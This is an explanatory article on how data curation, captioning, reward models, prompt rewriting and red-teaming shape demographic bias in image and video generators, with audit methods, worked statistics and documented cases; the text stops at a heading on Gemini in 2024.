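# How data curation, labelling and red-teaming shape bias in image and video generators

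## What is bias in an image or video generator, and at which points do people shape it?

Image and video generators are models that produce pictures or clips from a written prompt. They learn from very large collections of captioned material, and they fill in whatever the prompt leaves open. The prompt "a ceo" specifies only a job, so the model and the software around it determine the person's age, sex, skin colour, clothes and surroundings.

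Representational bias is a systematic pattern in how often, how well or in what roles a model shows a group of people or a culture. A single picture of a white man behind a desk isn't evidence of bias, but ninety out of a hundred may be, depending on what the number should have been, which people disagree about. Much of the pattern results from human choices, starting with curation, which determines the images, clips and captions that enter the training data, and continuing through the tests before release.

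### How a generator picks up proportions

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, engineers take a captioned picture, mix random noise into it, and have a neural network predict the noise from the mixture and the caption. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the mixture as

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

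where $x_0$ is the clean picture, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is a number that falls towards zero as the step $t$ rises, so that the late steps are almost pure noise. The training program adjusts the network to shrink its errors over a huge number of pictures. To make a new picture, the software starts from noise alone and has the network remove it step by step, with the user's prompt in the caption's place. Video generators apply the same idea to clips.

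The network makes its smallest errors when it matches the training data, whether or not that data is balanced. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) points out that we should therefore expect a bias in the data set to reappear in the output. If 80 of every 100 training pictures with the caption "ceo" show men, a network that had learned its task perfectly would turn noise into a picture of a male CEO about 80 times in 100.

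Real models depart from the proportions in their training data. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025), a small model trained on uneven mixtures of handwritten sixes and nines came close to the original shares, while deeper models tended to exaggerate the majority. Embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words of a prompt, can also skew the output. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) trained a model on equal numbers of male and female nurses and philosophers, but used biased embeddings. Women made up 59.6% of the generated nurses, and men made up 55.4% of the generated philosophers. Because the training pictures were balanced, the embeddings must have caused the difference.

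Engineers also choose the strength of guidance, a setting that makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. The software runs the network with and without the prompt and pushes the result further in the direction in which the two differ. According to *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026), this concentrates the output on the most typical pictures for a prompt and suppresses the rarer ones. Suppose a picture of a man is four times as likely to have the caption "a ceo" as a picture of a woman, and the two are otherwise equally common. Men then make up 80% of the output. Squaring the likelihoods, as a crude stand-in for strong guidance, raises the ratio to sixteen to one and the men's share to 94%. Real systems are more complicated than this, and engineers usually choose the setting with sharpness and accuracy in mind.

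Not every generator uses diffusion. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes ChatGPT's image generator as autoregressive, which means it builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation* says that this generator also learned from the joint distribution of online images and text, so the same reasoning about proportions applies.

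### How CLIP scores a match

One tool turns up at several points in the pipeline. CLIP is a model that scores how well an image and a text match. It has two networks, and one turns a picture into an embedding while the other does the same for a text. Training on a large number of image–text pairs pulls the embeddings of true pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

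$$C(z_i, z_t) = \frac{z_i \cdot z_t}{\lVert z_i \rVert\,\lVert z_t \rVert}$$

In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues average this score over many images and multiply it by 100. DALL·E 3, OpenAI's 2023 image generator, scored 32.0 on a standard set of captions, and its predecessor scored 31.4. Even good matches score far below 100, so the scores are useful mainly for comparison.

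A high CLIP score means that an image and its caption resemble the pairs in CLIP's training data, not that the caption is true. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #4* (2023) lists age, gender and race biases in CLIP, including a tendency to treat white, middle-aged and male as the default. If that default affects scores, a picture of a woman with the caption "ceo" could score lower than a similar picture of a man with the same caption, and a filter could drop it. This mechanism is plausible, but an experiment would have to confirm it for any particular filter.

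### "A ceo" from collection to release

Photographers, picture agencies and website owners make the first choices when they decide which executives to photograph and which pictures to post. A developer's data team then decides which images to collect. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), an unusually detailed account of a modern pipeline, describes a collection of billions of image–text pairs. About 55% show nature, objects and places, 27% design and art, 13% people, and 5% artificially rendered text. These shares describe only the subjects of the pictures, so they don't show what proportion of the executives are men.

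Engineers then filter the data by writing rules and setting cut-offs, which they often apply through scoring models trained on other people's judgements. The Qwen team's seven filtering stages removed, among other things, broken files, duplicates, sexual and violent images, blurry or poorly composed pictures, and images with mismatched captions. The *LLaDA-Image* (2026) team discarded any image that scored below 60 on an aesthetic predictor (a model trained on human ratings to score how good an image looks) or below 4.0 on a separate quality model. A studio portrait of an executive probably passes these thresholds more easily than a dim phone picture of a woman who runs a haulage firm. Safety filters can also change who remains in the data, as OpenAI found with DALL·E 2.

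Every surviving picture needs a caption. On the web this is often alt text, the short description that a site's owner puts in the page's code. Betker and colleagues at OpenAI found such text too thin and too often wrong, so they trained a captioning model, steered it with a small set of long sample descriptions, and used machine-written captions for 95% of DALL·E 3's training mixture. For *Lens* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote English captions for all of the roughly 800 million images. People still decide what captions contain, but now through samples and instructions. This matters for "a ceo", since a captioner that works only from pixels has no way to tell who runs the company. It may leave the job out, in which case the generator learns nothing about the word from that picture, or it may guess from a suit and a large desk, in which case the generator is trained on the guess.

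During training, engineers choose the network, its text encoder and the mix of subjects at each stage. The Qwen team looked for categories in which the model did badly and added pictures to improve its results there. This method would improve pictures of executives outside Europe, China and North America only if someone had treated them as a category.

An annotator attaches labels or captions to data, and a rater is an annotator who judges quality, preference or safety. Raters start work once the model can generate images. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* describes annotators picking the best and worst of several pictures made from one prompt, after which an algorithm moved the model towards the best and away from the worst. Developers also use reward models, which learn from human judgements of generated images and can then rank new ones without a person. Developers choose the prompts too.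 In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), a prompt entered the tuning set only if another model classified it as fluent English with enough detail for a vivid image. This filter would probably reject "A ceo" as too short, and it would reject a detailed prompt in Hausa because it isn't in English.

When a user types "a ceo", many systems rewrite the prompt before the generator receives it. Developers write the instructions for the rewriting model, and in some cases people choose among its drafts, as they did in *PromptEnhancer* (2025). OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that people in the images from an early trial were mostly white, young and female, and that the company responded by having ChatGPT add more varied descriptions of people to vague requests. "A ceo" might then reach the generator as "a grey-haired Indian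 woman in a glass-walled office". The card also reports a side effect in early versions, which sometimes added people to scenes that had none.

Output filters check the finished picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes one check that screens the request and a second model that examines both the inputs and the result for policy breaches. Policy staff decide what counts as a breach. Because such a filter judges one picture at a time, it passes our picture of a CEO whoever it shows, and it cannot detect a skew that exists only across many pictures.

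In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model fail so that developers can find and fix the failures. It happens before release and often at several points during development. The testers are usually the developer's own staff, safety researchers and outside experts. OpenAI states that it does not intend the exercise as a comprehensive assessment of all possible risks. One image of a man in a suit for the prompt "a ceo" is not evidence of bias, so a tester has to enter the prompt many times, say a hundred, and count how many of the images show men.

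### Kinds of representational bias

Skewed frequency is the kind of bias that can be found by counting. When OpenAI gave its 2025 generator prompts for individuals that didn't specify gender, such as "a doctor", 79% of the people in the results were male. The figure for DALL·E 3 in the same test was 86%, although it had generated mostly women for its early users. Those users' prompts differed from the test prompts, and a model can skew one way for professions and another way for everyday requests.

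A model may also depict groups in stereotyped roles. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, found light skin in over two-thirds of the images for high-status jobs such as doctor and CEO, while darker skin was noticeably more common in images for low-status jobs. A model could have this bias even if its images overall showed a balanced mix of skin tones.

Erasure occurs when a group or its culture is missing from a picture that should contain it. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, collected examples of image-generator failures from students in Ghana, Nigeria and India. Given a prompt for an Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery (the Ewe are a people of Ghana and its neighbours), the model drew a white man operating on a sheep.

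Lower quality for some groups is harder to spot, because the generator may eventually produce an acceptable picture. In workshops for *Back to the Communities* (2025), participants from minoritised cultures needed more attempts than others to get a representative image, and some never got one.

Violation of local norms depends most on who is looking. For the prompt "An African man waving", a model showed a man waving with his left hand. Participants in Ghana told Rastogi and colleagues that their community frowns on this. *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024) sets out an older scheme that covers stereotyping, disparagement, dehumanisation, erasure and unequal quality of service, but the left-handed wave doesn't fit comfortably into any of these categories.

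### Which proportions should the output have?

Calling a set of CEO images "too male" means comparing it with a reference distribution, the proportions used to judge the output. The calculation is easy once someone has chosen the reference, but the choice makes a large difference. In an example from Nizam and Davis, a language model that looked up statistics for "a doctor" returned a target of 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. A target of 25% for each group would show Black doctors more than four times as often.

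Labour statistics offer a factual standard for who appears in generated images, one that developers cannot adjust to suit their preferences. A picture for a report on who runs companies would mislead if it showed a parity that does not exist. But the statistics vary by country and year, they include the results of past exclusion, and none exist for a prompt like "a happy person".

Equal shares require no statistics and include every listed group, which appeals to people who think images help shape expectations about who can hold a job. But each group's share depends on how the list divides people. OpenAI uses seven racial categories, including East Asian, Indian and Southeast Asian. Equal shares would give those three 43% of the output, but only 20% if they were merged into one category. Equal shares are also wrong when the prompt already determines who should appear. Wan, Subramonian and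 colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, cite the controversy over Google's Gemini as a case in which a push for even distributions led to inaccurate and offensive images. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) proposes a reference that depends on the prompt, so that a model isn't penalised for showing only men as athletes of the 2022 FIFA World Cup.

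The world population is a suitable benchmark for a product with users everywhere, because it makes no single country the default. But hardly any real office, street or school has the same demographic mix as the world. OpenAI similarly acknowledged that DALL·E 3's defaults might not match the make-up of any specific culture or region.

The remaining option is to let the user decide, since the user knows what the picture is for. Nizam and Davis built a tool in which the user sets a target and the software reports how closely the images match it. OpenAI says its figures do not imply a single correct balance, and it hopes eventually to tailor images from vague prompts to the user's location. Both approaches still need defaults, because many people will never change a setting. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that a user can also choose a biased target.

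This dispute is partly about what pictures are for, so measurement can't settle it. But some results look bad against almost any reference. In OpenAI's test of prompts for individuals, DALL·E 3 produced 90% white people and 0% Black people, which doesn't match equal shares, the world's population or the American workforce.

### Biased pictures and blind spots in testing

A blind spot is a kind of failure that developers do not see because nobody involved looked for it or recognised it. Bias is a property of the pictures, so it can exist whether or not testing has found it, and a blind spot can also involve failures other than bias. OpenAI, for example, knew about the bias in its model because it had measured and published the 79% male figure.

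A tester in California could look at the picture of the left-handed wave and pass it. The students who worked with Rastogi and colleagues filled in a form with standard options for the type of harm and the method of attack. For 15.3% of the submissions, they added comments under "other", and many of these described failures that the options did not capture. Research has similar gaps. Of the 36 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 32 examined gender and only 6 examined geography and culture.

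Outsiders struggle to tell whether a company hasn't measured a bias or has measured it without publishing the result. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and the card for version 2.5 report how well the safeguards stop prohibited content. Unlike the 2025 addendum, neither card gives shares by gender, race or skin tone, though OpenAI may have measured them.

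## How is bias measured, and what can an audit prove?

Researchers usually measure bias in a generator with an output audit, running a fixed set of prompts many times and counting who appears. Such an audit can show that the output is skewed, but not which step of the pipeline caused it. To find the cause, researchers have to examine the training data, test the scoring models separately or train new generators.

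### An output audit, step by step

An auditor starts by choosing prompts. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) used the template "A photorealistic portrait of a [emotion] person, front-facing" with one of six emotions or none. Only the emotion word changed, so they could attribute shifts in age, race or gender in the portraits to that word.

Results from one prompt template may not carry over to other wordings. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023), Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung tried four near-synonyms in Stable Diffusion prompts, including "a person" and "an individual", and found markedly different gender biases. Measured bias can also vary with the picture format. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026), 18% of the photos that GPT-Image-2 made from English prompts counted as biased, compared with 40% of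 the comics.

Next, the auditor generates many images per prompt. Wei and colleagues made 1,000 images with each of eight models under each of seven conditions, 56,000 in all. They labelled every face with FairFace, a classifier that estimates gender, race and age. A generated person has no real identity, so these labels record only how a viewer would probably perceive the face.

Finally, the auditor compares the shares with a reference distribution. Wei and colleagues took sex and age from United Nations population figures. No world statistics exist for race, so they had to make judgement calls. They assigned most countries to a single racial group and used census data for mixed countries such as the United States.

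Let $\hat p_i$ be the share of group $i$ in the output and $q_i$ its share in the reference. The simplest measure is the gap in shares:

$$g_i = \hat p_i - q_i$$

Total variation distance combines the gaps for all groups into one number between 0 and 1:

$$TV = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat p_i - q_i|$$

It equals the proportion of the output that would have to change groups to match the reference. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence penalises the near-absence of a group more heavily:

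$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, \hat p) = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{\hat p_i}$$

It becomes infinite if the output contains nobody from a group in the reference, which is one reason to also report total variation.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that an auditor generates 100 images of "a ceo" and finds 8 women. Compared with equal shares of women and men, the gap for women is −42 percentage points, total variation is 0.42 and KL divergence is 0.61. Compared with a labour statistic of 30% women, the gap is −22 points, total variation is 0.22 and KL divergence is 0.21.

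Another 100 images would probably give a slightly different count. The textbook 95% confidence interval for a share, with $n$ images, is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

which here runs from 2.7% to 13.3%. This formula is unreliable for small shares. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 4.1% to 15.0%. Both exclude 30%, so chance is a poor explanation for the shortage of women. If the auditor had made only 10 images and found 1 woman, the Wilson interval would run from 2% to 40%, and the result would be compatible with the labour statistic.

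Audits that count one attribute at a time can miss the underrepresentation of people with a particular combination of attributes. Wei and colleagues found that 36% of the faces from the generator FLUX were female and 8.8% were Black, but only 1.9% were young Black women. If age, gender and race were unrelated in FLUX's output, the figure would be 2.5%, and they interpreted the shortfall as a bias that single-attribute audits miss. The evidence for FLUX is weak, because the Wilson interval for 19 faces out of 1,000 is 1.2% to 2.9%, which includes 2.5%. The evidence is much stronger for Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the same calculation predicts 23 young Black women and the audit found 6.

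### Errors in the labels

A confidence interval covers only chance variation between batches of images. It doesn't cover mistakes in the labels, and these don't average out if the classifier errs more often in one direction. Teo and colleagues modelled the effect. If the true share of women is $p$, and the classifier correctly labels a fraction $a_w$ of women and $a_m$ of men, the measured share will on average be

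$$m = p\,a_w + (1-p)(1-a_m)$$

Suppose a classifier that is right 97% of the time for both sexes counted 8 women among the CEOs. It mislabels about 3 of every 100 men as women, so mislabelled men make up a large part of the 8. Solving the equation for $p$, the true share of women, gives about 5.3%.

Teo and colleagues tested how much classifier errors distort bias measurements by having crowd workers label about 9,000 images from each of two older generators and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. Even with a gender classifier that was about 97% accurate, the estimated gender share was off by 5% of the true value. Their correction reduced this error to 0.6%. Earlier papers, including one of their own, had reported fairness improvements of 0.3% to 2.4%, which are smaller than the uncorrected error.

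The correction works only if the classifier's accuracy figures hold for the pictures in the audit. Wei and colleagues report that FairFace is 97% accurate for gender and 90% for race on real photographs, and 73% for age across three collections. To check it on generated faces, they wrote prompts that stated the person's gender, race and age, and treated the prompt as the correct answer. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) used the same method on 1,832 faces, with prompts such as "a group of three Black women". But a generator explicitly told to draw a Black woman may draw an unusually clear example, so the classifier could be less accurate on faces from neutral prompts.

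Human raters also struggle with some groups. In a test by Wei and colleagues, 19 raters labelled white, Black and Asian faces with 89% to 97% accuracy but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. FairFace was weak on some of these groups too, so the team merged them into "Others". This made the labels more reliable, but the audit could no longer detect whether any one of the merged groups was missing.

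Auditors also exclude images of people whom their software can't classify. Wei and colleagues replaced every image in which the software found no face. This happened most often with images of fear, because several models drew people with their hands over their faces. The pipeline in *BiasIG* (2026) discards a picture if its labelling model repeatedly returns "unknown". Most audits also use only two gender categories, and only six of the papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed considered others.

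### Comparing clusters instead of assigning labels

In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) grouped images by visual similarity instead of assigning each face a gender or race. They first made 2,040 reference images with three generators, using 68 prompts that combined 17 phrases for ethnicity with four for gender, such as "woman" and "non-binary person". A model that answers questions about pictures turned each image into an embedding, and an algorithm grouped the embeddings into 24 clusters.

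The team then generated images for 146 professions and assigned each image to a cluster of reference images. For an image of a laboratory technician, the researchers could see which words appeared in the prompts for nearby reference images, rather than giving the person a label such as "white man". One cluster, whose reference images came largely from prompts for white men or for people of unspecified gender, held 40% of the profession images.

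To compare the result with American labour statistics, the study ranked the professions by their share of women workers and divided them into fifths. The generators' figures are the share of images in clusters where "woman" was a prominent prompt word.

| Professions, by share of women | US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
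| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to the workforce figures for professions at both ends of the range but fell well short in mixed professions. DALL·E 2 fell short across the whole range, and its images barely varied with the share of Black workers. In the professions where Black workers made up 22.1% of the workforce, 4.5% of its images fell in clusters with prominent words for Black people.

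The method still depends on the phrases in the reference prompts, which the team based on North American categories. Some of the "woman" clusters also contain many images from "non-binary" prompts, and an image of a woman without the features that generators associate with the word could be assigned to a different cluster. This makes the comparison with the workforce approximate. The differences between generators are more reliable, because the team used the same clusters for all three.

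### Searching for biases nobody listed

All these audits begin with a list of attributes, so they can't find a bias that isn't on it. *TIBET* (Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write the list. GPT-3 proposes kinds of bias that might affect a given prompt and writes variants of the prompt for each one. For gender, the variants of "a ceo" might be "a male ceo" and "a female ceo". The generator makes 48 images for each version, and another model answers questions about them. Its answers are used to count concepts such as "man", "glasses" or "office".

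The tool then calculates how far the counts for the original prompt overlap with those for each variant. If $w_c$ and $w'_c$ are the counts of concept $c$ in the two sets, the score is

$$CAS = \frac{\sum_c \min(w_c, w'_c)}{\sum_c \max(w_c, w'_c)}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that the 48 images of "a ceo" show 40 men and 8 women, and that the images for each variant show only the sex named in its prompt. If we count only those two concepts, the overlap is 40/56, or 0.71, with the male variant and 8/88, or 0.09, with the female one. TIBET scores how unequal these overlaps are on a scale from 0 to 1. This example scores 0.62, and an even split between men and women would score 0.

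In a test of TIBET with 100 prompts, people agreed with 90% of the biases that GPT-3 proposed. But GPT-3 proposed only 54% of the biases that people identified, or 87% of the social biases, such as gender and age. The inequality scores correlated moderately (0.51) with people's ratings of how biased the images were. TIBET therefore broadens the search for biases, but the search now depends on a language model, which may miss some.

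OpenBias similarly uses a language model to propose biases for existing captions and a second model to classify the generated images, as *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) explains. *MineTheGap* (2025) instead searches for prompts that expose bias, and reports cases that OpenBias missed. For example, for "A person wears purple and black striped socks", OpenBias's analysis covered only the colour of the socks.

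In *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) measure bias without first proposing which biases to look for. Their software captions every image, counts all the objects and measures how unevenly they occur. To check the method, they deliberately altered some generators to favour McDonald's, Starbucks and Coca-Cola. The object counts became more uneven as they increased the bias. Few audits can be tested against a known bias in this way. But an uneven count of objects isn't necessarily a social problem, so a person still has to interpret the results.

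### Clips

In a video, a person's apparent gender or ethnicity can change from one frame to the next. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 frames per clip and used three vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, to label the main character in each frame. They then combined the answers into one label per clip by majority vote. For 400 clips, these labels had a correlation with human judgements of 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity.

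The Temporal Attribute Stability score is the share of frames that match the clip's final label. If the final label is "man" and 14 of 16 frames show a man, the score is 0.875. The score measures consistency across frames, not fairness, so a generator that showed only white men would score 1 if the labels stayed the same throughout each clip.

The ethnicity score is each group's actual share minus an equal share, nominally one seventh for seven groups. But the published scores add up to zero across only the groups that appeared in the clips, which suggests that the equal share was calculated from those groups alone. If so, a group's score can fall because other groups disappeared, even if its own share barely changes. After one round of tuning, the number of groups fell from four to two and the score for white people dropped from 0.64 to 0.37, but the scores imply that white people's share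 only moved from 89% to 87%.

Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, measured associations instead of shares. They took 20 frames from each five-second clip, turned them into CLIP embeddings and averaged these. For each clip $v$ of a person, they calculated how much closer it lay to a set $A$ of pleasant clips than to a set $B$ of unpleasant ones:

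$$s(v) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(v,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(v,b)$$

The effect size $d$ is the difference between two groups' average values of $s$, divided by the standard deviation across all their clips. By convention, a $d$ of 0.8 is large. With 30 clips per set, the clips of European Americans were closer to the pleasant set than those of African Americans ($d = 1.13$).

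The method ranked ten categories of image much as people did, with a correlation of 0.91. But CLIP has its own racial biases, so part of the measured association could come from CLIP rather than Sora. Averaging the frames also hides flicker, which the team limited by using plain backgrounds and little movement.

### Counting words in captions

Some audits examine the training data directly. Large image collections rarely have demographic labels, so researchers count words in the captions. *SoUnD Framework* (2023), for example, lists the words that most often accompany queer identity terms in LAION-400M, a collection of over 400 million image–text pairs.

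The standard measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$PMI(x,y) = \ln\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

In an invented collection of 1,000,000 captioned pictures, a filter keeps 10%. The word "woman" appears in 20,000 captions, so about 2,000 of those pictures would survive if survival were unrelated to the word. If 3,000 survive, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of "woman" and survival is ln(3,000/2,000), or 0.41. If only 1,000 survive, it is −0.69.

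PMI doesn't show how many pictures it is based on. A word in 20 captions would have a PMI of 0.69 if 4 of its pictures survived filtering instead of the expected 2. In an audit of a filtered collection, *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) found the same PMI, −0.95, for search terms covering "white" and "Latino", although the "white" terms matched 9,617 surviving captions and the "Latino" terms matched 26.

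Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, used several measures of association to rank labels by how much more closely they were associated with "man" than with "woman". The top 100 labels from two of these measures had only 7 in common. They recommend normalised PMI, which adjusts for how common a label is. But no formula can recover information that a caption omits. For example, captions often leave out that a person is white, so counting captions that contain "white" misses many pictures of white people.

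### Designs that can locate a cause

An output audit measures the combined effect of all the steps in the pipeline, so it can't show which step caused a bias. To isolate one step's effect, researchers have to change that step, or compare its input with its output, while keeping everything else the same.

The simplest such design compares a collection before and after filtering. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) measured the share of captions containing each identity word that passed a CLIP filter. If the filter is the only step between the two versions, it must have caused any change in the collection's makeup. The comparison doesn't show which feature of the images or captions the filter responded to, or whether a generator trained on the filtered collection would behave differently.

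Researchers can test a scoring model for bias by giving it two pictures that differ in one attribute, along with a caption that doesn't mention the attribute, and comparing the scores. Cai and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures of men and women of the same ethnicity doing the same thing, such as baking in a cozy kitchen, then scored them against a prompt that said only "person". Across 42 activities, one reward model's scores strongly favored the men, while the scores from others slightly favored the women.

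The comparison works only if the pairs match closely. Because a generator makes each picture separately, changing "man" to "woman" may also change the clothes, the lighting or the kitchen. Averaging over 100 images per prompt reduces random differences but not systematic ones. If the women always had brighter kitchens, the light might explain the difference in scores. Editing only the person in a single picture would give stronger evidence.

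Researchers can test whether a step changes the finished generator by training twin models that differ only in that step and running the same output audit on both. Cai and colleagues built two reward models from 2.94 million pairs of images of men and women, labelling the man as the winner of every pair for one model and the woman for the other. They used each to tune the same video generator. Men's share of the clips, originally about 90%, rose to 98% with the first and fell to 65% with the second. Only the labels differed, so they explain the gap. Ideally, researchers would repeat each training run, because two runs with identical settings can also differ by chance.

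Published models rarely differ in only one respect, so comparing two of them rarely isolates the cause of a bias. The video generator T2V-Turbo-V1 shows slightly more men than the model it came from, but its developers tuned it with the reward model HPSv2.1 and two other scoring models, so the comparison doesn't isolate HPSv2.1's effect. When Cai and colleagues tuned a closely related generator with HPSv2.1 alone, men's share fell from about 90% to 61%.

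### What outsiders can do

Anyone who can prompt a generator through an application programming interface (API) can run an output audit, TIBET, or Sun and colleagues' video test, because these need only finished pictures or clips. Users can also change one word in a prompt and compare the outputs, which shows the word's effect on the whole product, including any hidden rewriting or filtering.

Auditors with such access can't tell which part of the product is responsible for a bias. Luccioni and colleagues could not rule out that OpenAI was altering their prompts to DALL·E 2, or confirm that they were using the same model from one day to the next. Outside auditors therefore need to record their dates, settings and prompts and keep the images.

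When a model's weights can be downloaded, researchers can fix the model version, control the settings and retrain copies that differ in one step. They can also compare many models with the same method, as *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) did with Vice and colleagues' open-source code. But weights don't include the pictures that a developer rejected before training. To test the effect of that filtering, outsiders would need the unfiltered collection and enough computing power to train a generator twice.

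## Which biases have been documented in released systems?

Most documented cases come from journalists and academics who could see only a product's output, so they rarely identified which stage of the pipeline caused the bias. The main exception is Google's explanation of the Gemini failure in 2024, because the company could inspect its own system.

### Jobs in early image generators

In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) compared images from DALL·E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion with American labour statistics. They kept the first 50 images of people for each job and paid crowd workers to label apparent gender, race and age. The share of women was within five percentage points of the labour statistic in only 8 of 43 jobs for DALL·E 2 and 7 for Stable Diffusion.

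A five-point margin is strict for a sample of 50 images. A generator that had a 50% chance of drawing a woman in each image would miss a 50% target by more than five points in almost half of all samples. Chance variation is smaller for jobs that employ mostly one sex, so a generator that matched the statistics should pass for more than half of the 43 jobs, but both models passed for far fewer.

The shares of women in DALL·E 2's and Stable Diffusion's images of each job correlated with the real shares in the workforce, at 0.84 and 0.87, but their errors mostly exaggerated real imbalances. DALL·E 2 drew almost no women as CEOs or computer programmers, and Stable Diffusion drew almost only women as nurses and housekeepers. There were exceptions. For example, Stable Diffusion overrepresented women among pilots and police officers. DALL·E 2 produced no Black people in 72% of the jobs, and Stable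 Diffusion produced none in 37%.

Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023) covers 5,100 images that reporters generated with Stable Diffusion, 300 for each of 14 jobs and three crime terms. The reporters judged gender by eye and used the average colour of the facial skin to sort people into six skin types. Only 3% of the judges in the images were women, compared with 34% of real American judges. People with darker skin made up 70% of the fast-food workers in the images, although 70% of fast-food workers in the United States are white. They also made up more than 80% of the inmates in the images, while people of colour are less than half of the prison population in federal figures.

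The gender results are easier to interpret than the racial ones. Lighting affects the average skin colour measured in an image, so an inmate shown in a dim cell could be counted as having darker skin, but it can't explain the shortage of women in the images of judges. Bloomberg also acknowledged that skin tone and race are different things.

Neither Naik and Nushi's study nor Bloomberg's identifies the stage of development that caused the bias. Naik and Nushi had no access to DALL·E 2's training data. Stability AI, which distributes Stable Diffusion, told Bloomberg that all AI models have biases representative of their training data. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tests it. Stable Diffusion's training data came from LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion captioned images, and Bloomberg did not report how many of the judges in those images were women.

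The early models often ignored requests for someone other than the default. When Naik and Nushi asked Stable Diffusion for "a male receptionist", 53% of the images showed women, and 24% of its images of "a female police officer" showed men. Images that went against a job's usual gender also tended to look less like real photographs.

Midjourney, another image generator, failed in a similar way in 2023. Michigan Public (2023) reported on tests by a researcher working with Koen Peeters Grietens, an anthropologist at the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp. Midjourney could draw Black African doctors and suffering white children, but it failed when asked for both in one picture. When asked for doctors helping children in Africa, it sometimes put giraffes and elephants next to Black physicians. Since it could draw each group separately, a lack of pictures of either group can't fully explain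 the failure. The training data may have contained few scenes with both, or the model may have been bad at combining what it had learned, but the tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Correction by changing the prompt

In July 2022 OpenAI announced a correction to DALL·E 2 for prompts that describe a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". The company said it had applied the technique "at the system level", which suggests that it changed other parts of the system rather than the generator itself. OpenAI didn't explain in the announcement how the technique worked.

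OpenAI wanted its generated images to reflect the diversity of the world's population. Taken literally, this standard would make about half of the firefighters in those images women, and most of the firefighters Asian. OpenAI had to choose a standard, because matching the demographics of American firefighters would have been equally factual but produced a very different result.

OpenAI reported that users became 12 times as likely to say that DALL·E's images included people of diverse backgrounds. This is hard to interpret without a starting figure, since rises from 1% to 12% and from 8% to 96% are both twelvefold. Users can also call a set of images diverse when its demographics are very different from the world's. Stanford HAI's 2023 policy brief *Demographic Stereotypes* reported that DALL·E still showed substantial biases despite OpenAI's guardrails, often in less straightforward ways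 than Stable Diffusion.

OpenAI reported in October 2023 that DALL·E 3 had defaulted to showing mostly white, young and female people in an early trial. To correct this, engineers changed the instructions that ChatGPT followed when it rewrote vague requests.

OpenAI then scored several set-ups by how well the rewritten prompts matched the behaviour it wanted. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another and don't measure any group's share of the images. The new instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and adding a second rewriting step, with a model trained for the purpose, raised it to 77.1. OpenAI launched with the version that scored 64.0, citing trade-offs between speed, performance and user experience. It therefore knew of a set-up closer to its ideal but accepted less variety in return for a faster and simpler product.

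Added descriptions can also affect people they weren't meant for. In one of OpenAI's examples, the prompt described a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist and gave an ethnicity only for the man. The violinist also looked Asian when he was described as Asian, but her appearance didn't change in the same way when he was described as African.

OpenAI says it addressed the skew in DALL·E 3 by rewriting prompts, but it doesn't say which stage caused the skew. Comparing the model with DALL·E 2, which drew men in 70% of Naik and Nushi's images for "person", doesn't help much to identify the cause, because OpenAI also loosened its training filters between the two models.

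### Gemini in February 2024

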